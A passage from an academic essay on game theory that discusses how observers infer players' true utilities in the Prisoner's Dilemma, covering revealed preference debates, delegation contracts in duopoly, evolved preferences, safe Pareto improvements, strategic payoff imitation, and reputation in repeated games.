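Binmore's best reply is that he meant the payoffs to come from one-person decisions, not from the game itself. In these decisions, some of which may be hypothetical, Ann either knows Bob's move or there is no Bob. An observer who wants to know how she ranks mutual cooperation against mutual defection can offer her a direct choice between the two. Lehtinen grants that payoffs can have this meaning. The reply answers both of his objections, at least for games like Ann and Bob's.

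It also changes what the argument proves. Ann's choices in the simpler problems are not her choice in the game, so the argument has to connect them. Lehtinen objects that Binmore breaks his own rule here, because a player who knows the other's move is in a different game. If choices in different games could be used to analyse the dilemma, one could equally note that Ann would choose mutual cooperation over mutual defection, and conclude that she should cooperate. Binmore could answer that he asks about Ann's other choices while modelling, and uses only her consistency when he analyses the game. That seems a good answer, but it makes step 3 a substantive claim about Ann.

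She could fail to satisfy it without being muddled. Perhaps she sees cooperating as a way of trusting Bob, so she cooperates when she does not know what he has done but takes the extra dollars when she does, because there is nothing left to trust him about. Binmore would presumably say that the observer described the outcomes badly, since "3 dollars each, after trusting Bob" is a different outcome from "3 dollars each". He says the same about Sen's example of a guest who will not take the last apple from a bowl. He is also willing to describe outcomes by states of mind, such as having an umbrella on a wet day instead of just having an umbrella.

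Lehtinen answers that observers can redescribe outcomes this way only if they already know what matters to the player. Most people can guess how rain affects the value of an umbrella, but it is much harder to guess whether Ann minds getting her money through someone else's uncooperative choice. The experiments on rejected offers that Weibull cites suggest that players do care about such things. The approach was supposed to do without psychology, but the observer needs some to know whether a payoff measured outside the game still applies inside it.

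Some outcomes cannot be offered as a choice outside the game. Lehtinen borrows an example from Hausman in which Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth, who may accept or refuse. Darcy would much rather she accepted, but he cannot choose "Elizabeth accepts of her own accord" in this game or any other. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2024) objects to appealing to what Darcy would choose if he could, because a hypothetical choice is a prediction rather than a choice. Making that prediction requires attributing to the agent a disposition to choose in a certain way if he believed he had those options. Hausman regards that disposition as a mental state.

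### Preferences as total evaluations

Hausman instead treats preferences as "total subjective comparative evaluations". They are comparative because they rank one alternative against another, whereas a person can want something without comparing it to anything. They are subjective because they rank the alternatives as the agent understands them. They are total because they include everything relevant to the agent's choice except her beliefs and the constraints on what she can do. Hausman allows that an evaluation may rest on a whim and that the agent may abandon it as soon as she thinks about it.

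Preferences of this kind help cause choices, but only together with beliefs. Hausman repeats an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala, in which Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli despite having opposite preferences. Vincent likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed. Similarly, a selfish Ann may cooperate only because she is wrong about what Bob will see.

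Hausman and Binmore disagree about what preferences are, but they give the observer similar advice. *Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations* (Lehtinen 2013), a review of Hausman's book, notes that both hold that people who cooperate in what looks like a Prisoner's Dilemma are either irrational or playing some other game. Hausman's reason is that if commitments not counted in a player's payoffs could override them, nobody could predict what she would do from a description of the game.

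If payoffs are defined by what players choose, no one can knowingly choose against her own preferences, which Sen thinks people do. In one example, Sen lowers the shade of his aeroplane window so that the passenger beside him can play a silly computer game. Hausman says that Sen most prefers to lower the shade, given the rules of courtesy he accepts. Lehtinen does not find it very plausible that Sen preferred this, and thinks it hard to say whether a commitment belongs in the payoffs, the constraints or the solution concept.

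The commitment of the club member from the first section can be modelled in three ways. If it goes into the payoffs, she prefers to maximise the total takings and is not in a dilemma. If it is a constraint, she wants the 5 dollars but cannot defect. If it belongs in the solution concept, she is in a real Prisoner's Dilemma and does not choose by maximising her own payoff. All three models predict that she cooperates, but only the last two include her private preference for the 5 dollars. The choice of model therefore matters to an observer who wants to infer her true utilities, though not to someone who only wants to predict her next move.

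### Recent defences

In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) gives two reasons why most philosophers of economics reject the idea that preferences are just patterns of choice. First, as in the problem of Tony and Vincent, nobody can infer a preference from a choice without knowing the agent's beliefs. Second, nothing can cause itself, so if Ann's preference for defecting is simply her defecting, it cannot explain why she defects.

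Johanna Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) accepts the point about beliefs but argues that the observer can use beliefs to describe an agent's options and still treat preference as a matter of behaviour. In one of her examples, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado, and it would be a mistake to say that Sam chose wasabi. Beck reports that, for Thoma, a good description should fit what the agent believes about her options and include any feature that would change her choice if she believed it to be present or absent. The observer does not have to say why the feature matters to the agent.

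Beck replies that the obvious reason a feature would change someone's choice is that the person's motives respond to it, so looking for such features amounts to looking for the person's preferences. This reply shows that Thoma and her opponents would collect much the same evidence. It less clearly refutes Thoma, because an experimenter can find out which features make a difference by varying them, without any theory of why they do.

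Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers the complaint about causes by rejecting the view of explanation behind it. On a unificationist view, a theory explains choices by fitting many of them into a common pattern. Beck thinks such a theory still misses something, and reuses Thoma's example of a woman who drinks coffee on ordinary days but tea before important meetings, to keep calm. An observer who sees her only on ordinary days will write a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea. This function perfectly summarises her observed choices but is false as a claim about what produces her choices. A defender of revealed preference can also call it false by counting what she would drink before a meeting, but that means appealing to choices nobody has observed.

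Thoma's *Reply to Hausman* (2023) proposes two stages. The observer first ascribes whatever preferences best capture the agent's choices in the situations of interest, and then asks which mental states explain the pattern. Thoma expects these to be attitudes to particular features of the options more often than total rankings of everything. For Ann, this would mean estimating her behavioural payoffs and then asking whether generosity, a rule or a habit explains them.

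An observer trying to infer true utilities cannot leave out the second stage. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a person with measurable happiness who always picks the option that makes them least happy, perhaps because of a bad rule of thumb. This person's choices are consistent and maximise a function, but that function ranks the options in the reverse order of happiness.

### Whether a payoff matrix assumes maximisers

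Some people would settle the argument by definition: a game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if its payoffs come in the right order, whether or not the players maximise anything. Ann, or a computer program that always cooperates, could then be a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The usual reply is that the numbers are utilities. *The continued misuse of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, criticises teachers for blurring the difference between utility and time not spent in jail. Someone who cared about an accomplice would enjoy a successful betrayal less than the standard numbers imply, which is a good reason not to put material payoffs in the matrix. But this does not show that players must maximise the numbers in the matrix, because that depends on what makes a number a utility.

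If the number measures how good Ann judges an outcome to be, she may or may not act on that judgement. If it is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, the observer could derive it only because her preferences among lotteries were consistent. Using such utilities comes closer to assuming that she maximises, but Lehtinen points out that it is a methodological choice, not a tautology. Even then, someone who chose consistently among lotteries can later misread the payment table. The matrix alone therefore does not presuppose that players maximise. That assumption enters with the prediction that they will defect, which is part of the analysis of the game.

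### Complete payoffs

Binmore, Hausman and Lehtinen all want payoffs to be complete. *Philosophy of Game Theory*, by Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen, says that payoffs should include everything that may affect a player's choice except beliefs, and counts this among the most important methodological principles of game theory. The principle rules out a common kind of bad argument, such as that it was rational for Ann to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma because she cares about Bob. The payoffs should already include her concern for him.

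Defining payoffs by what players choose does not tell the observer which payoffs to put in the model. Binmore himself says that his interpretation makes it very difficult to choose payoffs for a real situation, and Lehtinen observes that in practice game theorists usually just postulate them. Inferring payoffs from behaviour is risky too. Binmore warns that if the theorist may fill in the payoffs afterwards, any behaviour in a finite game where players see every earlier move is compatible with backward induction (reasoning from the last move to the first). Lehtinen wonders why the same warning does not apply to dominance in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An experimenter can assume a solution concept and use the results to measure preferences, but those results cannot also test the solution concept.

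Binmore judges candidate payoffs by whether they predict behaviour beyond the data they were fitted to. He says that about half of inexperienced subjects cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and that this could be because they care about others or because they are unconsciously following a norm suited to repeated dealings. But behaviour changes markedly as people gain experience, so a utility function fitted to beginners will not predict what the same people do later, let alone in other games. Lehtinen replies that an unconscious norm is as much a psychological hypothesis as generosity is, and that one can want results that carry over without believing in revealed preference.

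The test is still useful. If Ann really gives Bob's dollars a weight of 0.75, the same weight should predict her choices when the payments change, when Bob moves first, and after she has played fifty times. A club member would also pass the test as long as the club's rule applied.

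## Agents that act on payoffs other than their own

A rule required the club member to choose by payoffs that were not her own. An agent can also do this for its own benefit. If other players can tell which payoffs it is acting on, they will respond to them, and the agent may gain more from their response than it loses by not acting on its true payoffs.

Suppose Bob moves first and Ann sees his choice before making hers. Both care only about their own dollars. Ann will defect whatever Bob does, and he knows this, so he defects too and they get 1 dollar each. Now suppose something makes Ann choose according to the inequality-averse utilities from earlier, and Bob knows it. She will match whatever he does, so he cooperates and they get 3 dollars each. Ann's true utilities still count only her own dollars, so being unable to act on them leaves her 2 dollars better off.

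She would do even better if Bob believed that she had changed when she hadn't. He would cooperate, she would defect, and she would get 5 dollars. So anyone who thinks that an agent has adopted other payoffs for its own advantage has to explain why it accepted 3 dollars instead.

### Commitment and delegation

The economist Thomas Schelling made commitment a central subject in *The Strategy of Conflict* in 1960, mostly by working through examples of threats, promises and bargains. Myerson (2009) argues in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that the book changed the course of game theory. In the 1950s most game theorists used models that recorded only what each group of players could guarantee itself. These models left out who moves when and who knows what, and Schelling's examples depended on both. The game form includes whether Ann can bind herself and whether Bob can see that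 she has, so an observer who leaves these out is modelling the wrong game.

One way to commit is to hire someone who wants something else. In the model of Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, two firms sell the same product. Each has an owner who wants profit and a manager who decides how much to produce. The owners first choose how to pay their managers, and the managers then choose their outputs, knowing both contracts. A contract puts a weight $w$ on profit and $1-w$ on sales revenue. If $p$ is the price, $c$ the cost of making one unit and $q$ the firm's output, the manager maximises

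$$w(p-c)q + (1-w)pq = (p - wc)q$$

A manager with such a contract therefore behaves exactly like a profit-maximiser whose unit cost is $wc$.

Suppose the price is 18 minus total output and each unit costs 6. If both managers maximise profit, they make 4 units each, the price is 10, and each firm earns 16. If one owner switches to a weight of 0.6 on profit and 0.4 on sales, her manager makes 5.6 units. The rival manager, who expects the extra output to push the price down, cuts back to 3.2, and the first owner's profit rises to 17.92. If both owners switch, the managers make 4.8 units each, the price falls to 8.40, and each firm earns 11.52.

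| Profits | Owner 2 rewards profit only | Owner 2 also rewards sales |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner 1 rewards profit only** | 16, 16 | 10.24, 17.92 |
| **Owner 1 also rewards sales** | 17.92, 10.24 | 11.52, 11.52 |

The owners face their own Prisoner's Dilemma when they choose between these two contracts. If they can choose any weight, the equilibrium is still 0.6.

An observer who sees only prices and outputs, and assumes that the firms maximise profit, will underestimate their costs. Selling one more unit lowers the price of all the others by 1, so a profit-maximiser expands until the price minus its own output equals its unit cost. With a price of 8.4 and an output of 4.8, the observer would infer a unit cost of 3.6, when the true cost is 6. Watching the firms respond to changes in demand would not correct the mistake as long as the contracts stayed the same, because the managers would keep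 responding as if a unit cost 3.6. Nobody in either firm is confused or insicere, since the owner wants profit and the manager wants his pay, but the firm, treated as a single agent, acts on a function that does not describe its owner's interests.

The direction of the error depends on how the firms compete. If they sell slightly different products and compete on price, Fershtman and Judd find that each owner wants a less aggressive manager, because the rival will respond to a price rise by raising its own price. The weight on profit then goes above 1, both firms earn more than ordinary profit-maximisers would, and the observer would overestimate their costs. The distortion disappears for a monopolist, who has no rival to influence, and shrinks towards zero as the number of competing firms grows. Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*,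 show that price and quantity competition lead to the same outcome if owners have enough control over their managers' incentives.

All of this requires the rival manager to know the contract. If he makes 4.8 units whatever the contract says, an owner does best to reward profit alone. Her manager will then cut output by a quarter and earn her 12.96 instead of 11.52. Fershtman and Judd reply that contracts last a long time, that managers would learn each other's incentives through repeated play, and that every owner wants her manager's incentives to be common knowledge. The last point seems weaker than the others, because an owner wants her rival to believe in the sales contract but would gain by secretly amending it.

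### Preferences under selection

A distortion can evolve without anyone choosing it. In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed what economists now call the indirect evolutionary approach. Each individual has a subjective utility function and plays to maximise it. The material payoffs from that play then determine how common the utility function becomes, through reproduction or imitation. The subjective utilities are the individual's true utilities, not a pretence, though they may differ from the material payoffs that led to their spread.

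Alger and Weibull (2018) explain in their survey, *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, that the results depend heavily on whether players can see each other's preferences. One of their examples uses Ann and Bob's payments and starts with a population of selfish players, who all defect and get 1 dollar each. A few mutants then enter who value mutual cooperation at 7 instead of 3 but are otherwise the same. If everyone can tell who is a mutant, the mutants can cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. When they make up 1% of the population, they average 1.02 dollars against 1 dollar for the selfish players, so they spread.

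Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya generalised this in 2007 to symmetric two-player games with finitely many actions, and allowed any utility function to appear as a mutant. If preferences are observable, a population can be stable only if its members get the highest material payoff that two players using the same strategy can achieve. In the dilemma, that means mutual cooperation. If preferences are unobservable, a stable population must play a Nash equilibrium of the material game, so in the dilemma everyone defects.

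The result for unobservable preferences is about how people behave, and many different preferences are consistent with that behaviour. Inequality-averse players who all expect each other to defect will also defect, and will earn exactly what selfish players earn. An observer who knew that preferences had been unobservable as they evolved could therefore conclude that people behave selfishly in this game, but not that their preferences are selfish.

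When players can see each other's preferences, selection favours altruism in some games and spite in others. The duopoly is one of a family of games, studied by Helmut Bester, Güth and later Alex Possajennikov, in which each player's utility is its own payoff plus some multiple of the other player's. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, give the stable multiple as $\kappa/(2-\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ measures how much one player's action helps the other (or harms it, if $\kappa$ is negative). In the duopoly each firm's profit is its output times 12 minus total output, so $\kappa$ is −1 and the multiple is −1/3. Selection would favour firms that count each dollar of their rival's profit as a loss of 33 cents. Two such firms would make 4.5 units each and earn 13.50 each, less than the 16 each that two ordinary profit-maximisers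 would earn. In games where one player's effort helps the other, $\kappa$ is positive and the stable preference is altruistic.

A small distortion shows why this happens. Suppose one manager puts a weight of 0.95 on profit and the other a weight of 1. The first makes 4.2 units instead of 4. If the rival stayed at 4 units, the first firm's profit would fall from 16 to 15.96. But the rival cuts back to 3.9, so the first firm's profit rises to 16.38. Near the best choice, a slight error reduces profit very little, while the rival's response can raise it by much more. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, report that in almost every game and for almost every family of distortions, some degree of distortion benefits the player. The argument suits games like this one, where players choose from a continuous range. A slight change in Ann's utilities, by contrast,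 would leave defection dominant, so play would not change.

### The problem of mimics

Larry Samuelson (2004), in *Recent Developments in Evolution and Economics*, objects that these results assume players can observe each other's preferences. If they cannot, everyone faces the same behaviour from opponents, so whoever acts most like a material maximiser does best. Even with observable preferences, a mutant does better still if it shows every sign of the prevailing preferences but has material ones, like the Ann who gets 5 dollars. A complete model would have to let preferences and the signs of them evolve together, and Samuelson regarded how such models behave as an open problem.

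DiGiovanni and colleagues keep the assumption, though they grant that it is substantial and that players often have an incentive to send false signals. They defend it by citing theorems on repeated games which show that, under certain conditions, players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule come to predict each other accurately. This helps against some mimics, since an Ann who takes the 5 dollars reveals that she is one. It does not help against a mimic who keeps cooperating to protect her reputation, but the other players lose nothing by trusting her while she cooperates.

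DiGiovanni and colleagues raise a different objection, that the earlier models assume every agent works out a best response, when an agent might simply commit to an action. In the duopoly, a firm that always made 6 units would force a profit-maximising rival down to 3. Once the model includes such agents, other-regarding preferences are no longer uniquely stable. If working out a best response also carries a penalty, the only stable strategy in a single game is to play the ordinary equilibrium action by rote, which in the duopoly means making 4 units.

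But an agent that plays many games needs a separate rote action for each. With a large enough penalty on the number of such game-specific settings, the simulated populations again settled on maximising an other-regarding utility function. The paper argues that complexity costs also disadvantage mutants that cooperate only with each other, because these mutants need a more complicated strategy. If so, stable populations may not have to be efficient. The theory also gives an observer a reason to watch an agent in more than one game, since a firm that makes 4 units out of habit and one that calculates its profit behave the same until conditions change.

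### Coarse utilities

An agent can also commit by ignoring differences between payoffs. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (Halpern, Heller and Winter, 2023) studies players who group a range of payoffs into one category and treat them all as equally good. In one example, a car buyer regards a price of $20,000 as just as bad as $22,000, and both as worse than $16,000, hoping to get an offer near $16,000.

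In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 10, and a lone defector gets 11. If both players treat all payoffs of 10 or more as the same, neither sees a gain from defecting, and mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Neither player benefits from giving up this way of grouping payoffs, because a player who did so and defected would leave the other with nothing, and the other would notice the loss and defect in turn. Ann and Bob could achieve the same result by regarding any payment of 3 dollars or more as good enough.

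Coarse utilities are a mild distortion, because they never rank a smaller payoff above a larger one. If Ann has coarse utilities, she might be indifferent between 3 dollars and 5. An observer can tell her from an altruist by increasing the amount Bob loses when she defects. This should not affect her choice, because her indifference depends only on her own payments. It did affect the choices of participants in Sefton and coauthors' sequential dilemmas, so coarse utilities over a player's own money cannot fully explain their behaviour.

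Like the other forms of commitment, coarseness works only if the other player can notice it. Halpern and colleagues show that their results hold if each player is likely enough to notice a change in the other's categories. When that chance is close to zero, only the ordinary Nash equilibria remain.

### Choosing a disposition

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier used a similar idea to argue that morality can be rational for self-interested people. Gauthier's constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against the rest. A straightforward maximiser does whatever is best for himself on each occasion. Gauthier assumed only that people can read each other better than chance.

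We can use Ann and Bob's payments to work out how reliably constrained maximisers must tell each other from straightforward maximisers. Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers. Let $r$ be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate when they meet. Let $s$ be the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one mistakes him for another constrained maximiser and cooperates while he defects. Otherwise both players defect. Constrained maximisers then average $1 + r - s/2$ dollars and straightforward maximisers average $1 + 2s$, so constrained maximisers earn more if $r$ is more than two and a half times $s$.

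Gauthier concluded from reasoning of this kind that it can be rational to become a constrained maximiser, and that it is then rational to cooperate in the dilemma itself. Binmore and others accept something like the first conclusion but reject the second, because choosing a disposition is a move in a larger game. In that game, Ann first picks what kind of player to be, other people get some evidence of her choice, and then she meets Bob. The calculation shows that constraint can be a good opening move for someone who maximises her own dollars in the ordinary way. When she reaches the dilemma, either her disposition binds her and she can no longer defect, or it does not and defecting would gain her 2 dollars.

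Gauthier held that if a disposition is rational to adopt, the acts that express it are rational too. Derek Parfit had argued instead that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally, for instance to become immune to a robber's threats, but that the later acts are still irrational. Parfit's objection seems right about how to model the situation, whatever one thinks about the word "rational". It also helps an observer see that Ann's cooperation with Bob is evidence of her disposition, and that only her choice to acquire that disposition might reveal her true utilities.

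### Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

Owners in the duopoly distort their managers' goals at each other's expense, but principals can also give delegates goals that differ from their own without harming anyone. For example, a firm might fear that a blackmailer will threaten to burn down its warehouse. It hires a negotiator and tells her to treat the burning of an empty shed as equally bad, and to give in to threats against the shed just as readily. If the blackmailer finds the shed an equally good target, he loses nothing by threatening it instead. If negotiations then fail, the firm loses only the shed. Protecting the shed is a surrogate goal, which the delegate is given so that threats target the shed instead of what the principal values. An observer who inferred the firm's utilities from the negotiator's concessions would wrongly conclude that the firm valued the shed highly.

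Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, give a more general theory in which the principals jointly tell their representatives to consider only some of the available strategies and to value the outcomes differently than the principals do. Such an instruction is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves every principal at least as well off as the default, with no need to estimate how the representatives are likely to play. Under certain assumptions about the representatives, they prove that finding a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases.

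A worked example comes from Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. Two players face a game of Chicken and may disagree about who would back down. Each might expect to win, so neither would accept a compromise. They agree instead to write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper and to let the papers determine what they then do:

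| What the players choose | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The better payoffs are possible because player 2 has a third move, conceding, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never concede without the agreement, since swerving is always better for them. Under the agreement, if only player 1 writes "dare", player 2 concedes and player 1 hands over 3, so player 1 ends up with 5 and player 2 with 3. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery in which they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve.

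Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This rescaling does not change the players' preferences, so each has the same reasons to write "dare" in the new game as to dare in the old one. They should therefore play both games the same way, and neither gets a lower payoff from any outcome than before. This assumes that the players treat the two versions alike, which is plausible for a computer program but less so for people, who may care how an outcome comes about.

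In this version the players keep their own utilities, and an observer who saw the papers could infer those utilities as well as in ordinary Chicken. An observer who saw only the final moves would not understand why player 2 chose a dominated action. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes another way to achieve the same end, in which programs that play for their principals renegotiate to replace an inefficient result with a better one. The programs can do this without altered payoffs, so a delegate's odd behaviour is not enough to show that someone has changed its goals.

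### Imitating other payoffs while under study

The agents discussed so far adopt other payoffs to influence rivals or partners. An agent has another reason to adopt them if someone is studying its behaviour to decide how to treat it.

Economists and computer scientists analyse this with Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then responds. A leader who does not know the follower's payoffs can try various strategies and infer them from the responses, but the follower may notice what the leader is doing.

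The duopoly becomes a Stackelberg game if firm 1 sets its output first. With unit costs of 6, firm 1's best output is 6 units, and firm 2 responds with 3. They earn 18 and 9. Suppose instead that firm 1 does not know firm 2's cost and tests it with different outputs, and that firm 2 always responds as if its unit cost were 2. Firm 1 concludes that it faces an aggressive, low-cost rival and settles on 4 units, to which firm 2 responds with 6. The price is 8, so firm 1 earns 8 and firm 2 earns 12 at its true cost of 6. No other pretended cost would earn firm 2 more if it has to respond consistently with it. The data fit firm 1's false conclusion perfectly, but a contract that gave firm 2's manager a weight of one-third on profit would explain them equally well.

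Jiarui Gan and coauthors showed in 2019 that followers can gain a lot by imitating another type of follower, and that leaders can lose a lot as a result. In related work on security games, where a defender tries to learn what an attacker wants, they found that the attacker's manipulation normally leads the defender to the cautious strategy she could have computed without learning anything about him. Georgios Birmpas and coauthors showed in 2020 that a follower who knows the leader's payoffs can efficiently compute which false payoffs to act on, even with an unlimited range to choose from. Yurong Chen and coauthors found in 2023 that a follower who doesn't know the leader's payoffs at first can learn how to manipulate the leader from the leader's responses.

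To defend against deception, Gan and coauthors have the leader commit in advance to a policy, a rule for what she will do after each pattern of responses. In the duopoly, if firm 1 could commit to making 6 units whatever it observed, firm 2 would gain nothing by pretending and would respond with 3. But to choose 6, firm 1 would have to know firm 2's cost, which is what it set out to learn. A leader who knows less has to find a policy that does reasonably well against every follower she might be facing, and Gan and coauthors found that computing the best one is often intractable.

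### When an observer can detect an adopted function

An observer cannot detect firm 2's pretence as long as firm 2 responds to every test as a firm with a cost of 2 would. To detect it, the observer needs a situation in which the best action under the adopted function differs from the best action under the agent's true utilities, and the agent takes the latter.

An agent that is only imitating will act on its own payoffs once imitation is no longer profitable. After firm 1 has irrevocably committed to 4 units, firm 2 earns 16 by making 4 units but only 12 by making 6. Its last choice would therefore reveal its true cost, but too late for firm 1 to use. The observer learns this cost in time if firm 2 wrongly thinks the test is over, but learns nothing if firm 2 wrongly thinks the test is still running.

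An agent that has really bound itself will not revert to its own payoffs even when nobody is watching. The manager on a sales contract continues to act as if a unit cost 3.6. The observer therefore has to look at the point where somebody chose or could revise the function. Suppose one of the duopolists leaves the market. The remaining owner no longer has any reason to reward sales, so she rewrites the contract, and the firm makes 6 units. A firm whose cost really was 3.6 would make 7.2. However, output of 7.2 units could also mean that nobody has changed the contract yet.

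Information from outside the game can also reveal the gap. Accounts that put the unit cost at 6 contradict the inferred 3.6, and the manager's contract explains the difference. Without the contract, the accounts show only that the firm is not maximising profit, and its owner might enjoy having a large market share. Public commitments provide narrower evidence. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) looks for safe Pareto improvements that rest on commitments the players can verify after the game. An observer with the same access could check whether an agent had kept its commitment, but would still have to work out what the agent hoped to gain by making it.

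Evolved preferences are a different case, because the agent may have no other utilities hidden behind them. If selection has made Ann averse to inequality, she will not start wanting only dollars when Bob leaves the room. An observer who treated dollars as her real utilities and her aversion as a strategy would attribute to her a purpose she does not have.

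## When the observer has the wrong game or the wrong beliefs

An observer can also misread what Ann wants because another part of the model is wrong. If the game, her options or her beliefs differ from those in the model, she may cooperate even though she cares only about her own money, or defect even though she dislikes inequality.

### Play that continues

In an earlier example, a 75% chance of another round made a selfish Ann cooperate. To find the general condition, suppose that the rounds go on indefinitely and that Ann values a dollar in the next round at $\delta$ times a dollar now. This discount factor can represent her impatience, the chance that play continues, or both multiplied together. Bob cooperates until Ann defects, and then defects for good. If Ann always cooperates, her payments are worth

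$$3 + 3\delta + 3\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\delta}$$

If she defects now, she gets 5 dollars once and 1 dollar in every later round:

$$5 + \delta + \delta^2 + \dots = 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying both by $1-\delta$ shows that cooperating is at least as good when $3 \ge 5 - 4\delta$, which means $\delta \ge 1/2$. Planning to defect later does not change the condition, because Ann would face the same comparison then.

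The threshold depends on how Bob would respond to a defection. Suppose he plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying Ann's previous move. Ann could then defect once and return to cooperation, getting 0 in the next round while Bob retaliates. This gives her 5 over the two rounds instead of $3 + 3\delta$, so she needs a discount factor of at least 2/3 to keep cooperating. With $\delta = 0.6$ she would cooperate with the unforgiving Bob but not with the forgiving one. The observer may never be able to tell which Bob Ann faces, because neither punishes her if she keeps cooperating.

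A patient, selfish Ann can also look averse to inequality. Suppose that $\delta = 0.75$ and that once either player defects, both defect in every later round. Counting later rounds, mutual cooperation now is worth 12 to Ann, defecting alone 8, mutual defection 4 and cooperating alone 3. This is the same order as in an assurance game and in the inequality-averse utilities from earlier. An observer who thought that Ann was playing a single round could wrongly attribute her cooperation to a dislike of inequality.

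In *Iterated prisoner dilemmas*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz warns against calling the payoffs of each round utilities. Suppose Ann and Bob play exactly a hundred rounds for money, and Ann is sure that Bob plays tit-for-tat. She earns 302 dollars if she cooperates until the last round and then defects, but only 104 if she always defects. If the payoffs in each round were her utilities, defecting would be best in every round whatever she believed about Bob. It is not, so the rounds are Prisoner's Dilemmas only in dollars, not in her utilities.

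The calculations above avoid this mistake only by assuming that Ann cares about the discounted sum of her dollars. Schwarz points out that few preferences have such a simple structure. Someone may always prefer 10 dollars to 5, but whether they prefer water or wine depends on what else they are having. If Ann cares about the pattern of play, such as never being the first to defect, no list of separate payoffs for each round will represent her utilities.

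### Reputation when the end is known

If Ann and Bob both know which round is the last, the usual argument for cooperation fails. Both should defect in the last round whatever happened earlier, so they should also defect in the round before it, and so on back to the first. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a small doubt about one player can undo this reasoning.

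Suppose Bob thinks there is a 10% chance that Ann can only play tit-for-tat. In fact she is selfish and can choose any move. If she defects after he has cooperated, he will know she isn't the tit-for-tat player, and both will defect for the rest of the game. An early defection therefore gains her 2 dollars once but loses her the gains from all later cooperation, so she behaves as the tit-for-tat player would. Bob then has reason to cooperate with her, whichever kind of player she is.

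Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit that depends on the payoffs and the size of the doubt, but not on the length of the game. With Ann and Bob's payments and a doubt of 10%, their formula implies that Ann is certain to play tit-for-tat while more than 62 rounds remain. With a doubt of 1%, the threshold rises to 602 rounds. These limits are loose. In one of their examples, the opponent is certain to play tit-for-tat, and the formula allows for defection in the last ten rounds, although it should occur only in the last one.

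Even if Bob knows that Ann is selfish, she will keep playing tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving him if she is not sure that he knows. He will pretend to be deceived, because he profits from it too. An observer who assumed that their moves reflected their real payoffs and beliefs would be wrong about her payoffs and his beliefs.

In a second model, each player suspects that the other may prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. Long cooperation is again possible, but only if both players have this suspicion, and even then some equilibria lack it. This explanation is therefore weaker than the first, which guarantees cooperation in a long enough game.

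Reputation is one of several possible explanations for why Flood and Dresher's two colleagues did not defect in all hundred rounds. The last round gives the best evidence of whether a player is selfish, because a selfish player who understands the game defects there, while one who cares enough about the other's winnings still cooperates.

### Games inside other games

Repetition is only one way a game can be larger than the observer supposed. The political scientist George Tsebelis (1990), in *Nested Games and Rationality*, treats every apparently bad choice as a disagreement between the actor and the observer about what was best. Either the actor chose badly or the observer missed something. Tsebelis concentrates on two things observers miss. The actor may be playing in several arenas at once, so a move has consequences outside the game under study, or may be trying to change the rules,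 which adds options the observer had not considered.

His opening example is the Finnish presidential election of 1956, in which an electoral college of 300 chose among three candidates. The 56 Communists wanted Urho Kekkonen, the agrarian candidate, and intensely disliked the Socialist, Karl-August Fagerholm. Yet 42 of them voted for Fagerholm in the first round, which eliminated the conservative incumbent, Juho Kusti Paasikivi. Fagerholm received 114 votes, Kekkonen 102 and Paasikivi 84. In the second round all the Communists voted for Kekkonen, who won by 151 to 149.

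If these 42 voters had backed their favourite from the start, Fagerholm would have come last with 72 votes, and Paasikivi would have beaten Kekkonen in the second round. They had ordinary preferences about who should be president, but they used the first round to choose Kekkonen's opponent. An observer who read their first-round votes as preferences would have got their rankings badly wrong.

The Socialists could have responded in kind by withdrawing Fagerholm. Kekkonen would then have lost to Paasikivi, which they would have preferred. Tsebelis attributes their failure to do so to a second arena, in which the leaders would have had to explain to their own activists and voters why they had withdrawn a successful candidate. The Communist leaders did not have this problem, because Kekkonen was not their party's candidate and their members were used to obeying party decisions.

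Tsebelis goes further and says that nested games are the only explanation of such choices by rational actors with adequate information. This follows from his assumptions, which exclude mistakes, and it means that failing to find the other arena would never count against the theory. The Finnish explanation is convincing because some of the evidence for it comes from outside the puzzling votes. The second round shows whom the Communists wanted, and the internal organisation of the two parties was on record. An observer who explained Ann's cooperation by an unspecified game with someone else would have no comparable evidence.

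### Outcomes described too coarsely

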